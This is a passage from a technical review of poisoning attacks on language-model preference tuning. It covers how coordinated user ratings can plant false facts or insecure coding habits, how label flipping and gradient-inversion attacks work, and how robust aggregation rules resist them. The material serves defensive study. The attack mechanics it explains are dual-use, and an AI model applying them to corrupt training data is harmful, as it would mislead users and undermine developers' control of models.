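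I expect the coding result would worry a developer more than the other results if it held for a production model, because people use coding assistants by making open-ended requests.

If an assistant's suggestions disable the check by default, its users may never look. Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier to change than facts because the model could already write both versions. The approvals only had to change which one it preferred, whereas a new fact has to replace an existing answer.

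None of this showed up in a general test of ability. The model attacked with the wag claims still scored around 60% on TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many academic subjects. A developer who checked only scores like these before a release would not notice the attack.

### Where the attack failed

The false facts mostly did not appear in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 ratings, with 10% to 40% of the ratings poisoned. When they asked about a wag or a piece of financial news, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, the falsehoods appeared in 16% of answers. A campaign is very unlikely to supply half of a large product's feedback.

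In a control experiment, the researchers put the false answers straight into the training data, attached to the plain question and marked as approved, which no ordinary user could do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-way questions and produced it in 93% of open-ended answers, so preference tuning can evidently teach a false fact. The attack through ratings fails mainly because what the model learns from a contrived prompt doesn't transfer to a natural question. A rater needs the contrived prompt because the model won't otherwise write the falsehood.

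The choice tests and the open-ended tests aren't perfectly comparable. For open-ended answers, the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each training step) one fifth as large and went over the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from collapsing. These settings may explain some of the gap in results.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO. With the same 2,000 examples and 10% poisoned, the paper reports 11% for two-way questions and 5% for open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this "comparable to KTO", which is hard to accept when the KTO figures are 51% and 65%. It is unclear from their wording whether 11% is the rate itself or the rise from the untuned model, but the effect is small either way.

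The ceilings on the factors don't explain the difference. In the first training step, a DPO choice pushes the two answers apart with a factor of β/2. Under KTO, a thumbs up on one answer and a thumbs down on the other push in the same directions with a factor of β/4. If β is the same, DPO should start out stronger. The paper doesn't identify the cause, which must lie in later steps or in the training settings. One experiment isn't enough to recommend DPO as a defence.

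Two further limits matter for a real product. Hillel and colleagues built the feedback log themselves, pairing prompts with prepared answers and assigning labels by rule, so the training data was tidier than a log of live conversations would be. The experiments also include no defence. All the poisoned ratings represent a single attacker, and a cap on ratings per account would easily catch 200 similar prompts from one account. A group could spread them over 200 accounts and vary the wording, but the researchers didn't test whether the attack would still work.

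### A hundred ratings among ten thousand

The most cited danger in these results is that clean ratings may not dilute poisoned ones enough to stop an attack. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings about financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model still gave the false answer 73% of the time, apparently in the two-way test, compared with 34% without poisoning. They conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings and much less on their share of the total.

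Their explanation is that the poisoned ratings all push in one direction, while the clean ones are about other things and push in directions that are largely unrelated. A bound from Yang and colleagues makes it possible to put numbers on this. Take K vectors, none longer than B, and let μ be the greatest similarity between any two of them, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. Their sum can't be longer than

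$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}$$

One hundred parallel pushes can add up to 100B, whereas 100 perpendicular ones reach only 10B. Reaching a distance of 100B would take 10,000 perpendicular pushes, and their sum would point in a different direction. Real ratings are neither perfectly parallel nor perfectly perpendicular, but the arithmetic shows how much a campaign can gain when its members agree on a target.

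The finding about the number of poisoned ratings depends partly on the training procedure. In the choice tests, Hillel and colleagues went through the data once, in batches of 33. Adding clean ratings meant more training steps, but the model still trained on every poisoned rating. If a developer instead drew a fixed number of ratings from the pool, adding clean ones would reduce how many poisoned ones it drew, and the poisoned share would matter a great deal.

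It also covers only a modest range. A large assistant may collect millions of ratings, and a result at one poisoned rating in a hundred doesn't establish what happens at one in a hundred thousand.

### How many preferences does an attacker need?

Attacks on preference data predate this experiment, but the earlier attackers had more control over the data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added whole comparisons to the training data to make a model mention a chosen person or organisation in a favourable or hostile way. *GREAT*, a later study of hidden triggers by Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), summarises attacks of this generation as needing as little as 1–5% poisoned data. *PoisonBench*, by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), turned such attacks into a benchmark and found that larger models were not reliably more resistant. According to Hillel and colleagues, *Best-of-Venom*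 and *PoisonBench* both assume an attacker who controls the prompt and the answers. Such an attacker doesn't need to get the model to write anything, which is the step at which the planted facts mostly failed.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest number of labels an attacker must flip to succeed. They assume a dishonest annotator who can see the whole labelled dataset and flip any label, but can't alter a prompt or an answer.

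Their method exploits redundancy in the labels. Suppose the reward model describes each answer by n fixed features and learns only how to weight them. Let the matrix Φ hold the difference between the two answers' features for each of N comparisons, and let θ list the labels, each written as the probability that the first answer wins. The trained reward model depends on the labels only through the product Φθ. This product has n entries while θ has N, so when there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model. The attacker can start from any successful attack and search the sets of labels that produce the same reward model for the one with the fewest flips.

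On real data, Kusaka and colleagues' method moderately reduced the number of label flips an attack needed. They started from RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. Their method removed 20% to 30% of the flips on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and 8% to 13% on one of 73,907. It removed none on a dataset of 3,820, where the models had more features than training comparisons.

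Some of the reduction in flips weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, for the model where the method removed 30% of the flips, the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. The attacker was still changing about 5,600 labels, far more than the 100 ratings in the fake-news test. But the two attacks had different aims, and nearly every comparison in a dataset has something to do with length, while very few concern one headline.

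Yang and colleagues study the same kind of attacker against DPO. They show that flipping one choice changes the gradient by exactly β times the difference between the two answers' directions. This holds for any model trained by gradients, although in a neural network the directions change as the weights do. A flip therefore changes the gradient more than an added choice does. At the start of training, an added choice has a factor of β/2, while a flip has a factor of β because it also removes an honest choice with a factor of β/2. An ordinary user can't flip anyone else's label, so a campaign would need roughly two added choices to match each flip.

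For a simplified model with fixed features, Yang and colleagues also prove a minimum. To move the trained model exactly to a chosen target, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient that the clean data would produce if the model were already at the target. It measures how hard the clean data would pull the model back. A smaller β makes each flip weaker and raises the minimum.

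The experiments in that paper are weak evidence of how many flips a real attack would need. Yang and colleagues first chose a set of flips, 7 out of 50 comparisons in one test and 10 out of 401 in another, and defined the target as the result of those flips. They then checked whether their algorithms could find the same flips. The tests show that an attacker who can see the features may be able to choose labels efficiently, but not that ten flips are enough to give a model a belief of the attacker's choosing.

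The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed is roughly constant comes from pretraining, when models first learn language from text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attackers wrote every word of the poisoned documents, including a trigger that clean text would hardly ever contain. The same number may not be enough for a rater who can only approve a model's answers.

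| Work | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison |
|---|---|---|
| *Best-of-Venom* | Prompts, answers and preferences | 1–5% of the preference data |
| *PoisonBench* | Prompts, answers and preferences | A share of the preference data |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Any label in a dataset the attacker can read | Somewhat under 5% of labels, or thousands |
| Yang and colleagues | Any label, with knowledge of the model's features | 7 or 10 flips, in tests built around them |
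| Souly and colleagues | Whole documents | About 250 documents |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and ratings only | 100–200 ratings for two-way questions; 5,000 for a weak effect on facts in open-ended answers |

### Why it matters whether count or share decides

Yang and colleagues report a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that the number of poisoned comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. A large pool of honest feedback would then offer real protection, which seems to contradict the experiments with 100 ratings and 250 documents.

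The minimum number of label flips suggests how both could be right. The clean data's resistance to an attack comes through $g^\dagger$, and in the simplified model a clean comparison adds to that resistance only if the attacker's change would alter how the model ranks its two answers. Ten thousand ratings of recipes and cover letters do nothing to keep the model truthful about an invented animal. If the attacker wants longer answers in general, almost every clean comparison adds resistance, and the number of poisoned ones has to grow with the dataset. So honest feedback probably dilutes a campaign only where both concern the same behaviour.

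Any defence that relies on an honest majority has a problem when the poisoned ratings concentrate on a subject that few other people rate. One hundred poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones are about 1% of the total, well within what a median or trimmed mean can tolerate in theory. But they may be the only ratings on that subject. The honest ratings could then provide no information about the weights the attacker wants to change, and the poisoned ratings would be the majority for those weights.

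If a campaign's effect depends on its share of the ratings, a developer can protect a model by attracting more honest users. It can also estimate the danger by reading a random sample of ratings. If it has 10 million ratings and staff read 10,000 of them, the sample would contain about 100 ratings from a campaign that supplied 1% of the total. It would most likely contain none from a campaign of 100 ratings, since the expected number is 0.1.

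If the number of ratings determines the outcome, the developer has to limit how many one source can contribute, or search for clusters of similar ratings. It could also write its own correct comparisons on subjects that attract campaigns, which would counteract them in a way that ordinary feedback does not. Versions of DPO designed for noisy labels are less obviously suited to this. Yang and colleagues point out that work on noisy preferences typically assumes random errors, not an attacker who picks the target.

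The developer could use less compute by training on a fixed number of ratings drawn at random. If it drew 100,000 from a pool of 10 million, about one rating from a campaign of 100 would reach training. The developer would also discard 99% of its honest feedback, including most of what users had said about rare subjects.

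## Whether poisoned data can imitate any malicious update

A person who rates an assistant's answers can't send the developer an invented gradient, but defences against invented gradients may still be worth having if bad data can do the same damage. A defence that withstands every possible update also withstands an update computed from poisoned data. However, a developer who faces only poisoned data might get by with a weaker defence.

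*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives the best argument that poisoned data can imitate malicious updates. It proves that in one kind of federated learning, an attacker who only chooses data can steer the model to essentially any target that an attacker who fabricates updates could reach.

### From a malicious update to a dataset

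The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each participant has a model of their own, $\theta_n$, and everyone also shares one, $\rho$. Training looks for the models that minimise

$$\sum_n \mathcal L_n(\theta_n,D_n)+\sum_n R(\rho,\theta_n)$$

The first sum measures how badly each personal model fits its owner's data, $D_n$. The second penalises the distance between the personal models and the shared one, which lets participants with little data benefit from the others' data. The penalty may be the squared distance, $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2$, or the plain distance, $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert$, where λ sets its strength. In each round, every participant sends the gradient of their own penalty, which pulls the shared model towards their personal one, and the server adds up these gradients.

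An update-level attacker can send any pull it chooses. If that pull converges to a constant and the shared model settles at the attacker's target, a participant who follows the rules could exert the same pull with a suitable personal model. The attacker can therefore choose a false personal model once, keep it fixed, and follow the rules from then on.

Next, the attacker replaces the false model with data by collecting examples and labeling them as that model would. With enough examples, training recovers the false model, which then pulls the shared model as close to the target as the attacker likes.

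In a simple example, the model has one weight, the penalty is squared and λ = 1. Ten honest participants have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and an attacker wants the shared model at 1. At that point, each honest participant pulls the shared model back with a force of 2, for a total of 20. To balance this, the attacker's false personal model has to be 10 above the target, at 11. The shared model is the average of the eleven personal models, which is 11/11 = 1.

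Under the plain-distance penalty, each participant pulls on the shared model with force λ at any distance. The ten honest participants together pull ten times as hard as the attacker, so the model stays at 0, and neither an invented update nor a dataset can move it to the target. The theorem covers both penalties because it only establishes that the two attackers can achieve the same results, even if neither can achieve anything.

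The proof requires the loss to be convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that training can't settle on a solution that is only locally best. The learning rate must be constant, and the invented updates must converge, which excludes an attacker who keeps changing tactics. The system must also know which user supplied each example. Finally, the learner must recover a user's preferred model whenever that user provides enough data, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property local PAC* learning and prove that linear and logistic regression have it. These simple models predict a number or a category from a weighted sum of the inputs.

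The result depends on the attacker having "enough data", and the theorem sets no limit on how many examples one participant may supply. The loss adds up the errors on a participant's examples instead of averaging them, so someone with more examples has more control over their personal model. If the server accepted at most 1,000 examples from each participant, an attacker might be unable to keep a false model far enough from the shared one, and the proof would fail.

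### What the imitation costs

In linear regression with the squared penalty, a single example is enough. An example here consists of a question, written as a list of numbers, and a numerical answer. In the case with ten honest participants, the attacker can submit the question 20 with the answer 221. The false model at 11 would predict 20 × 11 = 220. The error of 1, multiplied by the question's 20, gives exactly the force that holds the attacker's personal model at 11 against the pull of the shared one. (The formula in the paper would give 219, apparently because of a sign error.)

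With 10,000 honest participants, the question becomes 20,000 and the answer about 200 million. The question grows in proportion to the number of participants, N, and the answer in proportion to N². Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that basic outlier detection could catch such an example. The attacker can keep the questions to an ordinary size, but then the number of examples needed grows with N². Someone who presses a thumbs-up button can't submit anything equivalent to an answer of 200 million, so they could only use the version with many examples.

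The researchers also tested the theory on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Ten honest participants had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted a model that labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, and every 9 as a 0. In the first test, the attacker sent invented updates. The attacker can work out the honest participants' combined gradient from the shared model's last movement, then send an update that cancels that gradient and moves the model to the target.

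This attack succeeded under the squared penalty and failed under the plain one. The researchers take the failure as a sign that simple defences such as the geometric median work, since the geometric median also minimises plain distances. But they tried only this attack against the plain penalty, and they note that it isn't the best one available there.

They then converted the successful attack into data by making images on which the false model was almost undecided between the ten digits. Such images show very precisely where that model draws its boundaries. Labelling random images with the false model would also work in theory, but might take far too many. 2,000 of the specially made images outweighed the 60,000 honest ones and caused the trained model to relabel every digit.

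The attacker needed so few images partly because it had freedoms an ordinary contributor wouldn't have. Some images contained pixel values outside the valid range, which a simple check would catch. With only valid pixels, the attack took about 100,000 images, in a test with two honest participants instead of ten. The attacker could also label each image with a list of probabilities for the ten digits. A contributor who can give only one digit per label would have to label the same image repeatedly to match that.

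Training was slow to converge, so the researchers started it near the solution they expected the poisoned data to produce. This is reasonable for testing where training ends up, since the loss has only one minimum, but it doesn't show how long a real attack would take.

### Whole neural networks

The theorem doesn't extend to a whole neural network, whose loss isn't convex. Swapping two of its neurons gives a different list of weights that behaves identically, so there is no single preferred model to recover from the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues apply their theory only to the last layer and keep the earlier layers fixed. In their test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the attacker supplied the last layer's inputs directly, because it is hard to find a picture that would produce them.

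*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) addresses that problem with gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research that reconstructs training images from the gradients they produced. The attacker starts with a malicious gradient and searches for images that would produce a gradient close to it. Such images may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has weights.

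The attacker in these experiments knows the network's current weights and makes new poisoned images at every training step. The attacker can't see the honest images in that step, but estimates their gradients from a separate set of similar images.

Bouaziz and colleagues inverted three gradient attacks. Only A Little Is Enough, which keeps hostile updates close to honest ones, did serious damage at low levels of poisoning. With 1% of the images poisoned, three of four training runs using plain averaging and basic stochastic gradient descent diverged. With 5% poisoned, the attack also greatly reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum, even though the server had set Multi-Krum to expect 10%. On average, Multi-Krum accepted 91% of the poisoned contributions.

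The same method failed to ruin a model trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, although invented updates ruined it easily. The table gives the model's best accuracy on held-out photographs under the A Little Is Enough attack. Without an attack it reached 67.1%, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Hostile share of each batch | Invented updates | Poisoned images |
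|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

The poisoned images mostly slowed training. With 20% poisoned, the model needed 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with four without an attack. Developers normally train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, so the attack's failure here is probably more informative for preference tuning than its success against basic gradient descent.

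The attack also did the most harm when the attacker could use any numbers as pixel values, less when they had to be valid, and the least when each poisoned image had to be very close to a real one.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study an attacker who receives ordinary training examples and can change some of the labels but not the images. In each round, the attacker sees the current weights and the honest gradient, scores every possible flip by how far it would turn the combined gradient away from the honest direction, and makes the highest-scoring flips up to a fixed budget. For a one-layer classifier under plain averaging, they prove that no other set of flips within the budget would do better by this measure in that round, though a less greedy choice might do more harm over a whole training run.

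Flipping 5% of the labels measurably lowered accuracy, and well-chosen flips generally did more harm than the same number of random ones. The method also worked on a two-layer network. It was designed to defeat averaging, but when the server used a median or trimmed mean, it still did nearly as much damage as A Little Is Enough did with invented updates. The tests covered flip rates from 5% to 45%, but the trimmed mean deleted only 10% of the values at each end, so the higher rates involved more corruption than that setting allowed for.

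Limiting the length of updates would hardly have helped. On average, the attacker's gradients were between 0.04% and 2.8% longer than the honest ones.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that the attacker often did better when able to flip a few labels in a large set of examples than when able to flip most of the labels in a small one. A larger set contains more labels that would do real harm if flipped. People who rate an assistant can choose which of its answers to rate, so a campaign has something like this wide access, although its members can't see which ratings would move the weights most.

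### Where invented updates do more harm

Two attackers may be able to reach the same target without being equally dangerous. Boudou and colleagues compare them by stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss on a test example can change when one honest training example changes. Stability limits how much worse the model does on unseen examples than on those it trained on.

The paper's main results concern an aggregation rule called SMEA, which finds the group of n − f updates with the smallest variance in the direction where they differ most, and averages them. Its theoretical guarantee is close to the best possible, but it isn't practical for a large system. With n = 100 participants and f = 40 expected attackers, a server that checked every possible group of 60 would have to compare about 10²⁸ groups.

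Poisoned data worsen stability by an amount of order f/(n − f), whereas attackers who control their updates directly can worsen it by at least order √(f/(n − 2f)). With n = 100 and f = 40, these expressions equal 40/60 ≈ 0.67 and √(40/20) ≈ 1.41. The formulas omit constant factors, so these values indicate the size of the gap only roughly.

An example adapted from the proof shows where the difference comes from. Participants propose changes to a single weight, and no data can produce a gradient outside the range −1 to 1. Thirty honest participants send 1 and thirty send −1, so the honest average is 0. The 40 hostile participants all send 2.06. The 60 updates that agree most closely are the 40 hostile ones and 20 of the honest 1s, and their average is 1.71.

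The hostile participants also watch what the others send. If a single honest example changes, they switch to sending an enormous number. SMEA then discards what they send, and the result falls back to about 0. One changed example therefore shifts every training step by about 1.71.

Someone who poisons data can't produce a gradient of 2.06, and has to choose the data before training, without reacting to what happens. According to the proof, one changed example can then shift each step by at most 1.33, plus a small amount that shrinks as the honest participants' datasets grow. With the constants restored, the gap in this example is clearly smaller than the gap between 0.67 and 1.41, although a cleverer update-level attack might widen it. The gap also grows as the hostile share approaches a half. With 49 attackers out of 100, the two formulas give 0.96 and 4.95.

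The lower limit on the harm from invented updates holds only when at least a third of the participants are hostile and the server uses SMEA. Below a third, it is unknown whether the harm from invented updates and the harm from poisoned data differ by more than a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues simulated 15 participants, one to seven of them hostile, and invented updates did more harm in every case. A campaign is very unlikely to control a third of a large assistant's raters, though it could easily supply a third of the ratings on an obscure subject.

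Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, studied training error and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They measure how far the trained model's loss, averaged over the honest participants, remains above the lowest possible value. Even if hostile participants can only poison their data, no method can guarantee to bring this error below the order of

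$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here ζ² limits how much the honest participants can disagree, measured as the average squared distance between their gradients and the mean of those gradients. The constant μ describes how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. The researchers also prove that a trimmed mean achieves the same order of error against update-level attackers if the share of hostile participants stays a fixed margin below one half. In their method, each participant sends a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one.

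The lower limit exists for the same reason that κ has a minimum, which is that the server can't determine which group of participants is honest. Hostile participants only need data that would be reasonable for an honest person with different preferences. Defending only against poisoned data therefore can't achieve a better order of error than defending against any malicious update.

With 100 participants, 10 of them hostile, the proven upper limit for the trimmed mean is about 3.8 times ζ²/μ once training has run long enough. The example behind the lower limit gives less than 0.03 times ζ²/μ. Both results are of the same asymptotic order, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 100, so invented updates could still do more harm than poisoned data in a particular system.

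These results are consistent with the stability gap. Training error depends on how accurately the server estimates the right direction at each step, and in the worst case both kinds of attack distort that estimate about equally. Stability depends on how the whole run responds to one changed example, which is where limited gradients and advance commitment help. Boudou and colleagues add that honest participants draw fresh examples every round in the 2024 analysis, while their own analysis fixes the data beforehand. Preference tuning on a stored pool of ratings resembles the fixed case. A product that collects new feedback every few hours falls between the two.

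Boudou and colleagues also object that the 2022 equivalence applies only to plain averaging. That accurately describes the server, which always adds up the pulls, but the plain-distance penalty gives the sum some of the robustness of a median. The theorem doesn't cover a server that uses a trimmed mean or Krum.

### A rater who can't write the answers

None of these papers trains a language model on ratings, so how they apply to a feedback campaign can only be inferred. The convex theory appears to cover a reward model that describes answers by fixed features and learns only how to weight them. In that case, the Bradley–Terry model of choice is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. The 2022 proof for logistic regression allows the questions to arrive at random, with the user supplying only the labels, so an attacker would not need to write any answers. One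 account could in principle match an invented update by voting consistently according to a false set of preferences.

This would require a personal reward model for every account, tied to a shared one, and no limit on votes. The products whose feedback systems are public don't appear to work this way. Where all ratings go into one pool, the argument is simply that a person who supplies enough ratings can outweigh everyone else unless the developer caps ratings per account.

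The comparisons must also vary in every direction that matters to the attacker, and for planted facts they usually won't. If an assistant never writes a false claim, no comparison contains it, and votes on other answers can't be relied on to teach it. This fits Hillel and colleagues' results, in which approvals changed the code the model wrote more easily than the facts it stated. A campaign is probably much better at imitating an update that changes the model's habits than one that plants a new fact.

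The attacks on neural networks are weaker evidence about what raters could do. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker adjusts individual pixels using the current weights, whereas a rater can change only the wording of a prompt and normally can't see the weights. The label-flipping attack is the closest match because its attacker can't alter the inputs. But that attacker sees the model in every round, replaces honest labels instead of adding votes, and wants to lower overall accuracy. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who can't see the model could train a stand-in and choose flips that harm it, but they expect this attack to be weaker and didn't test it. A campaign might use an open-weight language model as the stand-in.

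Raters fit the restrictions that make poisoned data less harmful in the stability result. They can't change their ratings during a training run, and if the developer clips long gradients, each rating has limited influence. Boudou and colleagues propose that federated systems use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let participants prove their updates came from data they had committed to, without revealing the data. A developer that computes every gradient itself already has this assurance, but such proofs wouldn't establish whether the data, or the ratings, were sincere.

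Many members of a campaign would be ordinary users who rate honestly except on one subject. In the 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues consider a version of this case, in which b of each participant's m examples are bad, and find that it adds an error of order (b/m)(σ²/μ), where σ² limits how much the gradients vary within one participant's data. Unlike the error from wholly hostile participants, this error doesn't grow with the disagreement between people. For the same total share of bad data, wholly hostile participants therefore do more harm when honest people differ widely. But if campaign ratings are a small part of every account's ratings, a server that only compares accounts could miss them, and the developer would also have to look for unusual ratings within each account.

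## When honest users disagree

A robust rule gives little or no weight to updates far from most of the others. This works well when honest participants send nearly the same update, because a distant update is then probably hostile. But people who rate an assistant's answers want different things from it, especially on contested questions, so the rule may discard honest updates along with hostile ones.

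### Six against three

Suppose ten accounts rate the same answer on a contested question, and the developer computes one update for each account. Six honest users push a weight by +1, while three honest users and one attacker push it by −1. The average across the nine honest users is (6 − 3)/9 = 0.33.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean, one value deleted at each end | 0.25 | 0.08 |
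| Median | 1 | 0.67 |
| Krum, with f = 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The median and Krum return the majority's position and discard the honest minority's updates. This would happen even without the attacker, since the median of the nine honest updates alone is also 1. The trimmed mean removes one update from each side, so it keeps most of the minority's updates and does slightly better than the plain mean.

The median still meets its guarantee here. The nine honest updates have a variance of 0.89, compared with 0.11 in the earlier example, where honest participants roughly agreed. With a tenth of participants hostile, the median's κ is about 5.1, so the guarantee allows an error of up to √(5.1 × 0.89), or about 2.1. Every number between −1 and 1 is closer than that to 0.33, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any value in that range.

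The median can also change suddenly. If three more attackers join and push by −1, seven of the 13 accounts are on that side and the median goes from 1 to −1, while the mean only moves from 0.2 to −0.08. The more evenly honest users are split, the fewer attackers this takes. If 51 honest users push up and 49 push down, three hostile accounts are enough to turn the median from 1 to −1, though the same three would be harmless if the honest users agreed.

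These errors also build up over a training run. Suppose the ten accounts all choose between the same two answers, A and B, and the developer trains on their choices with DPO, the loss for pairs of answers. As the model comes to favour A, each vote for A pushes less and each vote for B pushes more. If m is the margin by which the model favours A, the pushes balance under the plain mean when

$$6\,\sigma(-m)=4\,\sigma(m),\qquad\text{so}\quad\sigma(m)=0.6$$

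Training therefore settles where the model's probability of preferring A equals A's share of the votes. That share would be 6/9 (0.67) without the attacker, and is 5/8 (0.625) with the trimmed mean. The median, however, always equals the push from someone who voted for A. That push shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero, so the model keeps getting closer to certainty about A as training continues, even though honest users split six to three.

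### Where the disagreement comes from

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, survey the known limits of learning safely from users' data. They distinguish two reasons why honest users' updates differ.

Honest users really do disagree, and would complete "vaccines are" or "Republicans are" differently however much text each of them supplied. People can often guess who wrote a message from the text alone, which suggests that writing varies considerably from person to person. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast this with labelling images, where people usually give the same answer. Robust aggregation rules may therefore perform better in tests on handwritten digits than they would on ratings.

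Updates also differ because each person supplies so little data. If a user has m examples, the model has d weights, and the gradient for each weight varies by about σ from one example to the next, the user's average gradient will typically miss its true value by

$$\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$$

With four ratings, the estimate of an account's average gradient is off by half of σ√d, and with 400 ratings it is off by a twentieth of σ√d. Two people with identical tastes can therefore seem to disagree because one has rated four recipes and the other four poems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that language data produces a few extremely large gradients, which makes small samples even less representative.

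More ratings per account would reduce this noise, but not the real differences between people. A cap on ratings per account limits how much a single attacker can do, but it also makes honest accounts' updates noisier, so an attacker can hide among them more easily.

If honest users all drew their data from the same distribution and each supplied enough of it, an honest majority would suffice for secure learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this result but consider the condition unrealistic for models trained on what people write.

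### When the plain mean has the better guarantee

Peng and colleagues study robust aggregation rules when honest participants differ widely and the attacker can corrupt only labels. The participants are machines, called workers, that each hold the same number of examples. In each round, a worker computes the gradient on one randomly chosen example, adds it to a running average of its past gradients and sends the average to the server. A poisoned worker may have any number of wrong labels but otherwise follows the procedure.

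The result depends on four quantities. The share of poisoned workers is δ. The greatest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the honest average is ξ, so a larger ξ means more disagreement. The greatest distance between any poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average is A. The last quantity, ρ, describes the aggregation rule, whose output is never further from the honest average than ρ times the distance of the furthest honest message.

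Peng and colleagues measure error by the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over the training run. This would be zero if training had reached a point where no small change to the weights improved the honest workers' loss. However long training continues, some error remains, and they prove that it is at most of order

$$\rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust rule},\qquad \delta^2A^2\ \text{ for the plain mean}$$

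The expression for the mean is easy to derive. If the honest gradients average $\bar g$ and the poisoned ones average $\bar p$, the mean of them all is

$$(1-\delta)\,\bar g+\delta\,\bar p=\bar g+\delta\,(\bar p-\bar g)$$

which is at most δA from the honest average. Disagreement among honest workers doesn't appear in the formula because averaging them is exactly what the server is supposed to do. In the example with ten accounts, A and ξ are both 1.33, and δA is 0.13, which is the mean's actual error.

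No robust rule can have a ρ below the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. Peng and colleagues compare the rules when A is of the same order as ξ, so that poisoned gradients are about as far from the honest average as the most unusual honest ones. The table gives their formulas in units of ξ², with constants omitted. The FABA rule repeatedly deletes the update furthest from the average of those that remain.

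| Rule | Order of the remaining error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 4 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.02 | No guarantee |

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ², unless it is given the identities of the poisoned workers. When A and ξ are of the same order, the plain mean therefore does about as well as any rule can.

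With 10% of workers poisoned, the mean's advantage over the trimmed mean is small, and the omitted constants could easily matter more. The trimmed mean's full ρ includes a factor of 3√m, where m is the number of weights or the number of honest workers, whichever is smaller. With nine honest workers and a model of ordinary size, this multiplies the figure of 0.016 by 81. But all these figures are upper limits, and a rule with a worse limit may still do better in a particular case, as the trimmed mean did with the ten accounts.

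### How far a false label can push

The argument for the mean depends on A being at most on the order of ξ. An attacker who controls the updates they send can make A as large as they like, but an attacker who can change only labels can't.

Peng and colleagues prove this for softmax regression, a one-layer classifier that gives each class a probability. An example's gradient is its input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Changing the label changes only that difference, which stays between −1 and 1 for each class. With K classes and nonnegative inputs, A and ξ are both at most 2√K times the length of the largest average input on any worker.

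For A to be of the same order as ξ, however, ξ also has to be large. Peng and colleagues show that it is large in an extreme case where each honest worker holds examples of only one class, which no other honest worker has. With nine honest workers and ten classes, ξ is at least 0.8 times the length of the largest average input. A is at most 6.3 times that length, assuming the poisoned workers' inputs are of similar size. In theory, A could therefore be about eight times ξ, which would make the mean's error about 60 times larger than the table suggests. But when the researchers measured A and ξ in this extreme case, the two were close, so the mean's error was probably near what the table suggests.

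It is also possible to work out when the mean stops having the better guarantee. Even if a robust rule had the smallest possible ρ, the mean's limit would be lower as long as

$$A<\xi\,\min\left(\frac{1}{1-2\delta},\ \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The mean has the better guarantee only if A, the attackers' distance from the average, is at most a certain multiple of ξ, the distance of the most unusual honest user. That multiple is 2.5 when 40% of participants are hostile, 1.25 when 10% are, and 1.02 when 1% are. Against a small campaign, the mean therefore has the better guarantee only if the attackers are hardly any further from the average than the most unusual honest user.

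A campaign on a contested question may well satisfy this condition. If it supports a side that some honest users also support, its ratings produce much the same updates as theirs. But if the campaign plants a false fact, honest users who rated the subject would mostly agree with each other. Then ξ is small and A is comparatively large, so the median would do better, provided enough honest users had rated the subject.

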